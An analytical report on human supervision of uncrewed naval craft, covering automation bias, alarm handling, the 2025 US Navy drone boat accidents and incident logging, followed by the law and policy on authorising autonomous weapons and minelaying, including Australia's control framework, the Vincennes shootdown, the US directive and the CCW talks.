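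The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in October 2026 that NOAA's monitoring was insufficient for an area that pleasure boats often use. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the board recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to a craft's actual autonomy, operating area and mode. On the Great Lakes that year, the US Coast Guard had people remotely piloting its six Saildrone craft around the clock from control centres in three time zones. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) gives the safety of other vessels as the reason. Constant remote piloting is sensible, but it does little to reduce the number of people needed.

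### Calling plays

A navy can also raise the ceiling by shortening each interaction. Defence scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tried this with Allied IMPACT, a control station they demonstrated at Jervis Bay during Autonomous Warrior in November 2018. The operator did not steer individual craft. Instead, he called "plays", which work like a sports team's rehearsed moves:

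1. The operator picks a play, such as inspecting a point or searching an area, and marks the place on a map.
2. The software proposes which craft should go and by what route, given their speed, fuel and sensors.
3. The operator accepts the proposal or changes it.
4. The craft carry it out while the station displays their progress.

If entering waypoints by hand takes three minutes and calling a play takes 30 seconds, using plays raises the maximum number of craft an operator can supervise from 2 to 11, again assuming that each craft can work alone for 300 seconds. This gain depends on having a suitable play. For an unforeseen task, such as escorting a damaged yacht, the operator must still enter waypoints by hand.

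Published measurements of how operators performed at Jervis Bay are hard to find, and the Royal Australian Navy doesn't regard Autonomous Warrior demonstrations as test and evaluation. A laboratory experiment from the American research behind IMPACT is more informative. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant ran 24 missions with several kinds of craft. Software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information such as the commander's intent.

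People made better choices when the display also showed the software's reasoning and how uncertain it was. They took no longer to decide and reported no extra workload. But the software was wrong in three cases out of eight, which gave people frequent practice at rejecting it. The benefit may be smaller at sea, where an operator whose software is wrong once a month would get almost no such practice.

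### When alarms coincide

The fan-out formula assumes that craft need attention one after another, but alarms can coincide. If six craft raise an alarm together and each takes 30 seconds to deal with, the last waits two and a half minutes. If an alarm can safely wait only 60 seconds, one operator can handle three at once (60/30 + 1), even if she could supervise eleven craft when alarms don't coincide. In the open-sea encounter described earlier, an operator needed three minutes to understand and decide, with 2 minutes 20 seconds to spare, so she could handle only one such alarm at a time.

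Even unrelated alarms coincide fairly often. Suppose each craft raises an urgent alarm every ten hours on average, and the operator needs three minutes to handle each one. Over 30 days, a station with four craft would get about 4 alarms while the operator was busy with another. With ten craft it would get about 32, because the number of pairs of craft whose alarms can coincide grows much faster than the number of craft.

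Alarms with a shared cause are worse, since a jammer or a squall might set off all ten at once. Adding operators helps only if they are already on watch. It is usually better for a craft to make itself safe before it raises the alarm, for example by slowing down in open water. If an alarm can then wait ten minutes instead of one, overlapping alarms matter much less.

### Why a reliable machine is harder to watch

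Better software raises fewer alarms, but its remaining failures are harder for a person to catch. Suppose software misjudges one sonar contact in ten and a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, so that one contact in 100 gets through wrongly classified. An improved version misjudges one in 1,000. A reviewer who checks 200 contacts a shift now encounters a mistake about once in five shifts, expects none, and perhaps catches only 30% of the mistakes. Seven contacts in 10,000 then get through wrongly classified, down from 100.

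The improved software is still far safer, so this is no reason to keep the old version. The danger is that planners will assume the reviewer still catches 90%. They would then expect one contact in 10,000 to get through, and would be wrong by a factor of seven.

Experiments support the general pattern. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while software monitored for malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. They caught 33% of these when the software's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor did so well regardless of how the software behaved. This is a problem for shared supervision, because an operator with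 many craft always has something else to do.

People can also perform worse with software's help than without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared students who flew a simulator with and without a computer that prompted them about events. Students with the computer responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. The instruments showed both groups the same information. Relying on software instead of one's own checks is called automation bias.

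These participants were mostly not professional operators, and they worked for minutes or hours rather than weeks, so a navy shouldn't copy the percentages. The direction of the effect is more reliable. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that as software took over more of a task, people did better while it worked and worse when it failed, and they knew less about what was going on.

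Frizell and Weir divide a supervisor's knowledge of the situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor who glances at a map of ten craft may manage only the first. She sees that a Bluebottle is two miles from a trawler, but not that the trawler is hauling in its nets and about to turn. Frizell and Weir also describe how a navy can create this problem by accident when it cuts staff by automating two operators' jobs and asking one person to watch both systems, because nobody is then actively doing either job.

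People can also rely on software too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, people distrusted it even when it was reliable. An operator who reacts this way may steer a craft by hand through a channel that its software would handle better, while neglecting three other craft.

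### What helps

Alerts are the obvious remedy, but false alerts add up across a fleet. If each of ten craft gives one false alert every 100 hours and meets one real danger every 1,000 hours, the operator gets ten false alerts for every real one and will reasonably start to assume that the next one is false. Engineers can reduce this problem by grading alerts, so that an uncertain one puts a mark on the map and only a likely collision sounds a buzzer. Making alerts less sensitive would also reduce false ones, but the system would then miss some dangers.

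The Royal Australian Navy's "trust but verify" is good advice, but training alone probably can't instil it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated plant with an aid that was usually right. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not fully. Letting operators see software fail is likely to work better than telling them it can, but neither gives them more time to check.

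Explanations helped in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, but in Dzindolet's experiments, telling people why the aid might err restored their trust and led them to rely on it more, even when this wasn't warranted. A fluent explanation can make a wrong classification more convincing. The most useful explanation is one the operator can check against other evidence, such as "classified as a rock because it hasn't moved in three passes", shown beside the three images.

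Rehearsed takeovers are the most promising remedy, partly because planners can time them. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked to do so without an emergency. If operators vary as much, a planner who used the average would underestimate the delay in about half of takeovers. The drivers were also already seated facing the road, whereas an operator ashore may first have to work out which craft has the problem.

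A navy could rehearse without warning by planting false contacts in the operator's display, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The display would identify each planted contact as false as soon as she responded, so that nobody sent a craft after it. She would encounter failures more often, and the navy would learn how many she catches. If she finds 14 out of 20 in a month, her true rate is probably between 46% and 88%, which is imprecise but better than assuming 90%.

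Rehearsal also limits the loss of skill that Frizell and Weir describe. When software handles most situations, operators get little practice for the ones it can't handle. Just half an hour of manual control each week would probably help.

### The drone boat accidents of 2025

The two US Navy test accidents mentioned earlier show how software and people can fail together. The capsizing happened on 23 June 2025, while a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

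The navy's preliminary investigation indicated that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". A spokesperson told DefenseScoop this but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to "a human participant", but the navy's statement does not confirm this.

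Reuters obtained video of the July collision, in which one uncrewed boat hit another that had stalled. Reuters reporter Jeans names the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The stalled boat appears to have been Saronic's Corsair. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* identifies the boat that hit it as GARC-096, one of BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft.

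| | June capsizing | July collision |
|---|---|---|
| What software did | Obeyed a command to start the engine while the boat was under tow | One boat stalled, and the other did not avoid it |
| What people did | Towed a boat whose engine could still start, and may have sent the command | Tried to fix the stalled boat while another was moving nearby |
| Official finding | Preliminary: an "inadvertent command" | The navy declined to comment |
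| Still unknown | Who or what sent the command | Whether the second boat detected the first, and whether anyone tried to stop it |

Jeans's anonymous source partly blamed poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. A common architecture is meant to govern that kind of connection and might have prevented a garbled message, but it would not by itself have stopped a correctly formatted command to start the engine. To prevent that, the boat needs a towing mode that keeps the engine from starting no matter who sends the command.

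Jeans doesn't report how many craft each operator was supervising, so neither accident is evidence that one person had too many to watch. But the July collision illustrates how people concentrate on a craft that has failed and leave the working craft nearby unsupervised.

After the June accident, the participants held a safety stand-down and added safety procedures, which the navy didn't describe. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, according to two people who spoke to Jeans. L3Harris defended its product, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about why it paused the contract. The navy office that bought the boats also came under review because of what Jeans's sources called a series of setbacks. The navy had removed the office's head before either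 accident.

Later in 2025 the navy put its purchases of autonomous systems under a single executive, according to the GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, doesn't connect this change with the accidents, and had criticised the navy's divided organisation in a classified report that March. The navy kept using the boats, and in July 2026 a unit with its first specialist robotics sailors drove an explosive-laden GARC into a decommissioned assault ship while a second GARC filmed, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Having specialists run the boats is probably an improvement, but the successful attack is little evidence that engineers have fixed the fault between the two sets of software.

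### Intervening, recovering the craft and keeping its logs

A control station should have a written procedure for the moment when a craft misbehaves, because an operator under pressure will otherwise start by diagnosing the fault. A reasonable order is:

1. **Confirm who has control.** Stop any handover in progress, so that two stations don't send conflicting commands.
2. **Make the craft safe.** The orders should specify how. Stopping is right in open water and wrong in a ferry lane.
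3. **Move other craft away.** A boat at 30 knots covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so this comes before any repair.
4. **Warn people nearby** by radio, and tell the commander.
5. **Hand over the healthy craft** to another operator, or order them to hold at a safe distance.
6. **Disable the engine before anyone approaches or attaches a tow.** Use a switch on the craft itself, since software that has just failed can't be relied on to keep the engine off.
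7. **Copy the logs before restarting anything.** A restart may clear the fault and erase the evidence of it.
8. **Let the commander decide when to resume,** and under what limits.

The fifth step requires an operator with spare capacity. If every operator already controls as many craft as they can handle, nobody can take over the other craft. A shift of five operators with four craft each should therefore probably be able to run with four operators for an hour.

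A craft that is out of contact must already have the first five steps in its orders. It can make itself safe and either surface or head for a meeting point. The people who recover it begin at step six.

The logs should allow an investigator to reconstruct what the craft sensed, what its software proposed, which commands it received and from whom, and what it did. They should also include recordings of the operator's screen and voice. Without these, an inquiry might find that an alarm appeared at 14:02 but not that three other alarms were covering it, and the operator could be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The logs should also record the software version, because engineers may have changed the software by the time anyone investigates.

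The station and the craft should both log regular time checks against a common source, because clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. For example, if the station's log shows that an operator sent "stop" at 10:00:03 and the craft's log shows its engine starting at 10:00:05, the engine appears to have started despite the order. But if the craft's clock was four seconds fast, the engine started at 10:00:01, and the operator was responding to it.

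Storage is a smaller problem than transmission. Video at 4 megabits a second comes to about 43 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes a month, which fits on an ordinary drive but is too much for most satellite links. The full record therefore stays aboard and may sink with the craft. The craft can send short summaries ashore when it has a link and keep the last few hours in a protected recorder that floats free.

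None of this works if the recorder is off. NOAA's craft on Lake Erie had its cameras and video recording turned off, so there was no footage of the boat that hit it. A navy could set its craft so that they cannot leave port unless their recorders are running. On a secret mission, the commander may want less data on board in case an enemy captures the craft. Encrypting the log removes most of that risk and still leaves a record for an inquiry.

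## Authorising the use of force

With supervision and good logs, a navy can correct a craft that surveys the wrong strip of seabed, but it cannot undo an attack. If a craft might use force while out of contact, people have to make the decisions about force before it leaves.

### Where people decide

Several people make decisions that lead to an attack, and the first of them may do so years earlier:

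| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Officials who set requirements, and engineers | What the weapon can recognise, and whether anyone can stop it | Whether anyone should use it |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether the law forbids the weapon, always or in some circumstances | Whether a particular attack is lawful |
| Rules of engagement | Government and senior commanders | When, and against what, forces may use force | Whether this contact meets the rules |
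| Target approval | A commander with delegated authority | Which target, or class of targets, forces may attack | Whether the facts will still hold when the weapon arrives |
| Limits of area and time | The mission's commander | Where the permission applies, and for how long | Who else may enter the area |
| Calling off | Whoever is supervising the attack | Whether to stop it | Everything, if no message can get through |

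Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law of war. The law might permit an attack on any enemy warship, but a government that wants to avoid escalation might let its ships fire only if an enemy fires first.

Limits on where and when a craft may use force protect civilians only while the information used to set them remains true. Suppose a patrol aircraft confirms that an area contains no civilian ships, and the nearest one is a freighter 60 nautical miles away, travelling at 12 knots. The freighter could reach the area in five hours. After that, its safety depends on the craft recognising it as civilian.

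Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Its rule for operations at sea is more general and requires "all reasonable precautions", but the San Remo Manual repeats the duty to cancel. The law doesn't forbid weapons that nobody can recall once fired, such as shells. But precautions include the choice of weapon, so an officer needs a good reason to send a craft without a communications link when one with a link would have done the job.

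### The legal review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit it "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. They might approve an autonomous weapon for use in the open ocean but not in a busy strait.

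States need not publish their legal reviews of weapons, and they rarely do. Autonomous weapons are also harder to review, because lawyers depend on test data to judge whether the software can distinguish a warship from a ferry.

The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules. The Pentagon now wants legal reviews of counter-drone weapons finished within about ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That could be long enough to review a familiar type of gun, but it is probably too short for software trained to recognise targets, unless the testers have already answered the lawyers' questions.

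### Australia's System of Control

The Australian government explains how all these decisions fit together in a working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists the paper among those before a 2019 session of the UN weapons talks. The paper describes control as something a state builds up in layers, beginning with law and policy, design, testing, and the training and certification of users. Later layers cover the choice of weapon for a deployment, limits on its use, military controls on force, and an evaluation afterwards.

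Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats the paper as an attempt to fill a policy gap. States have general principles for military AI and engineers have performance figures, but little connects the two. A layered system at least identifies the stages at which someone must apply a legal standard.

The paper is often read as making the stronger claim that enough control earlier can replace a decision at the moment of firing. This claim has some merit. After a crew launches a homing torpedo, nobody decides anything further, yet few people would say that nobody controlled the attack. On a destroyer with Aegis in its automatic setting, the captain also decides before the threat appears.

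But most of the layers concern the weapon in general, whereas the law also requires each attack to be assessed. A review may establish that a weapon can distinguish warships from ferries in good visibility, but not whether the vessel ahead is a warship or how many civilians are near it at the time of an attack. Adding more general approvals wouldn't provide that information.

The layers also tend to miss the same faults. If five checks each caught 80% of dangerous faults independently, only about one fault in 3,000 would pass all five. But the lawyers, trainers and commanders may all rely on the same trial report. If that report overstates how well the weapon recognises wooden boats, the later checks will repeat the error, and the chance of missing the fault is closer to one in five.

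According to a working paper that the UN (2019) published for the same talks, limits on task, place and time reduce a weapon's unpredictability only to some extent, and machine learning brings unpredictability of its own. The paper describes supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon as absolute minimum requirements, but warns that even these are not a complete solution.

A GAO survey published in October 2026 gives some evidence of how well armed forces maintain controls over a weapon's life, though only for the United States. It covered officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and those on four said its requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's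 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a state that relies on earlier controls to justify giving up the last human decision needs to have those controls in place.

The System of Control is therefore a good account of what must surround a decision to attack. It can replace a decision at the moment of firing if a person has already decided on this particular attack in this place, recently enough that the facts still hold. A torpedo easily meets that condition. A craft that has been out of contact for three weeks would meet it only if its target could hardly change, which is not true of ships because they move.

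### The Vincennes

A person who decides at the moment of firing can also get it badly wrong. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, about seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, and its captain, Will Rogers, personally authorised the missiles while fighting Iranian gunboats.

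Members of the crew identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the error largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

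When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a senior officer had live information and the power to hold fire, which is the safeguard many critics of autonomous weapons ask for. The case is strong evidence that a human decision isn't a sufficient safeguard, but weaker evidence for leaving the decision to software. A system set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have fired. A system that refused to fire on an aircraft transmitting a civilian code would have spared the airliner, but an enemy could copy the code.

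Another officer judged the situation correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides* and was not in a gun battle at the time, later wrote that he had concluded the aircraft was no threat.

Earlier decisions also contributed. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and afterwards American commanders in the Gulf were under pressure not to wait too long before firing. The Aegis displays gave an aircraft's altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare readings to tell whether it was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays. Design and rules of engagement affected what Rogers believed when he decided, which supports Australia's view that control begins long before firing. A navy needs both the earlier controls and a well-informed decision about the attack.

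### Australia's policy on military AI

Australia's current rules for military AI are in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026). The department must use AI lawfully, follow a list of principles, and have controls in proportion to the risk. These requirements apply from research to decommissioning, and to the armed forces and the civilian department.

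The most concrete part concerns the "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for an AI capability at the current stage of its life cycle. The role passes to someone else when the capability changes stage, for example from acquisition into service. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must explain the risks, limitations and controls, and the department requires a written record of the transfer. An officer may delegate authority but stays accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

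Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when a weapon needs an Article 36 review, and this duty applies throughout the weapon's life. This is better than a single review at purchase because a software update can change how a weapon behaves.

The department does not require a person to approve each attack. It lists human-in-the-loop control, human-on-the-loop control and teams of machines as examples of "control models", and makes the Accountable Officer responsible for choosing an appropriate one. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* had asked whether a national policy should expressly require meaningful human control. The 2026 policy does not expressly require it, although it calls human judgement and accountability central to lawful use.

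It is also unclear whether the Accountable Officer is the person who orders an attack. The department's examples of the role are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who buy, maintain or certify equipment. Every official answers for his or her own contribution, so a commander who sends an armed craft to sea would be accountable for that decision. But after a wrongful attack, an inquiry could find one officer responsible for the craft, another for the mission and several more for the testing. The orders for an armed mission should therefore name both the officer who authorised the use of force and the one accountable for the equipment.

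The Australian policy's requirement of lawfulness adds little by itself, since Australia already had to obey the law. Moyes (2019), writing for the campaign group Article 36, likewise thought that states at the UN talks added nothing by agreeing, as a guiding principle, that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The Australian policy is useful because it requires keeping records and naming people, which an auditor could check.

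### The American directive and its overdue update

The equivalent American document is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not rule out a weapon that nobody supervises. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though some defensive weapons under an operator's supervision are exempt.

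In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as letting people monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly, this standard would be hard for a submerged weapon to meet, and the memorandum doesn't explain how it would apply to one.

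In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a person starts actions, but the revision foresees AI starting them while people monitor it. The revision also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because the doctrine describes a future and the official was describing current practice. The 2023 directive doesn't oblige the department to keep that practice.

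CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This matters for a navy that wants one control system for many craft. If software ashore chose the targets and sent them to the craft, a reviewer who examined only the craft would miss how the targets were chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls only for tighter wording of the existing terms.

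The update will also set the rules for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026. The command should reach its first operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The UN talks after November 2026

International rules might one day settle what each state now decides for itself. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that a group of government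 experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* gives the positions of most of the main participants, and the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua adds Ukraine's.

| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons |
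| About 100 states | Wanted binding rules fairly soon |
| Ukraine | Supported a protocol, or was at least willing to accept one |
| United States, Russia and Israel | Opposed the proposal for binding rules |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (not a state) | Wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest |

Ukraine's position is notable because the country uses partly autonomous weapons every day in a war for its survival. Russia caused the most visible delays. Diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's objections to the rules of procedure.

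The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Some observers therefore want to move the talks elsewhere. States did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and got treaties within a few years. Australia joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind Australia but not the United States, its closest ally, which would complicate any plan to share armed craft.

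Australia's position is harder to establish. The Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* called a ban premature in 2018 and argued that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, by the campaign group SafeGround, welcomes national measures such as a system of governance but also calls for new international law. Australia did not block the 2026 mandate, which needed consensus, but it is unclear whether it wants the result to be binding.

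### Mines that act after the craft has left

Australia's announcement of 19 October 2026 made the question of authority more pressing. Ghost Shark, an autonomous submarine, will be able to carry up to 12 sea mines, Altius aerial drones for surveillance and attack, or equipment for special forces, according to The Straits Times. The mines are the harder case because two machines act in turn. The submarine lays the mine, and the mine detonates days or months later when a ship passes.

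Nobody decides to detonate a mine of this kind. That has been true since the nineteenth century, and the law deals with it by putting duties on whoever lays the mine. The main treaty is the eighth Hague Convention of 1907:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour of its layer losing control of it.
- A moored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- No one may lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping.
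- The layer must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If it stops watching the mines, it must announce the danger area as soon as military needs permit.
- When the war ends, each side must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, whereas modern ones may respond to a ship's sound or magnetism. Most lawyers nevertheless apply its principles to these newer mines. The San Remo Manual extends the rules to mines in general, requires states to record where they lay them, and prohibits mining neutral waters. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached humanitarian principles by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping.

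Newer rules mostly leave sea mines out. The CCW's protocol on landmines excludes anti-ship mines at sea, and the US directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines altogether. It isn't known whether the instrument the experts are to develop will cover them.

Legally, the person who authorises the laying or arming of the mine decides whether to use force. That person must judge in advance which ships might pass while the mine is active. Using a Ghost Shark does not change the mine, but it affects the time between authorisation and laying.

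Suppose a commander authorises a minefield, and an autonomous craft leaves with orders to lay it on day nine. The two governments agree a ceasefire on day six, but the craft is out of contact until day twelve, so it lays the mines anyway. A crewed submarine that missed the signal could make the same mistake, but its captain might have heard the news on the radio, and would at least know that things could have changed. The simplest protection is to separate permission to travel from permission to lay, so that the craft brings the mines home unless it receives a signed message confirming that it may lay them. Requiring such a message on a survey could waste half the mission if the message were missed, but the rule suits minelaying because a navy can usually put right a failure to lay mines, but not a minefield laid by mistake.

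The duties to record and warn are also harder to meet. Until the craft reports, its navy knows only where the mines should be. If the craft is lost, the navy may never learn whether it laid them. The navy would then have to treat the whole planned area as mined, warn shipping and search all of it after the war. An order to lay mines should therefore specify when the craft must report, who will issue the warning, and what area the warning will cover if no report arrives.

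The law also restricts who may send the craft. It is unsettled whether an uncrewed submarine counts as a warship, and this matters more for minelaying than for a survey because laying mines against enemy shipping is a belligerent act.

### What Australia has said about these payloads

Australia has named the three types of payload. UA.News' *Australia approves mines and drones for Ghost Shark* reports that, according to Conroy, the government approved them after closed trials. The 2019 paper and the 2026 policy also apply in general terms, so an identifiable official should be accountable for each payload, and lawyers should have considered whether it needs an Article 36 review.

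Press accounts of the announcement do not report who may authorise a Ghost Shark to lay mines, whether a person must approve each target that an Altius drone attacks, or what happens if the drone loses its link. Public Australian statements on these points are hard to find, as is confirmation that lawyers have reviewed the mines and drones for use from this craft. The government may well have settled all of this in classified orders, since rules of engagement are normally kept secret so that an enemy cannot exploit them.

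That reason for secrecy covers the circumstances in which a craft may use force, but it is much weaker for the level of authority required. A public article for Australian Army officers states that a warship's principal warfare officer may never authorise the launch of a Tomahawk, and publishing this has not obviously helped an enemy. Australia could publish an equivalent rule for Ghost Shark, stating the lowest rank that may authorise it to lay mines.
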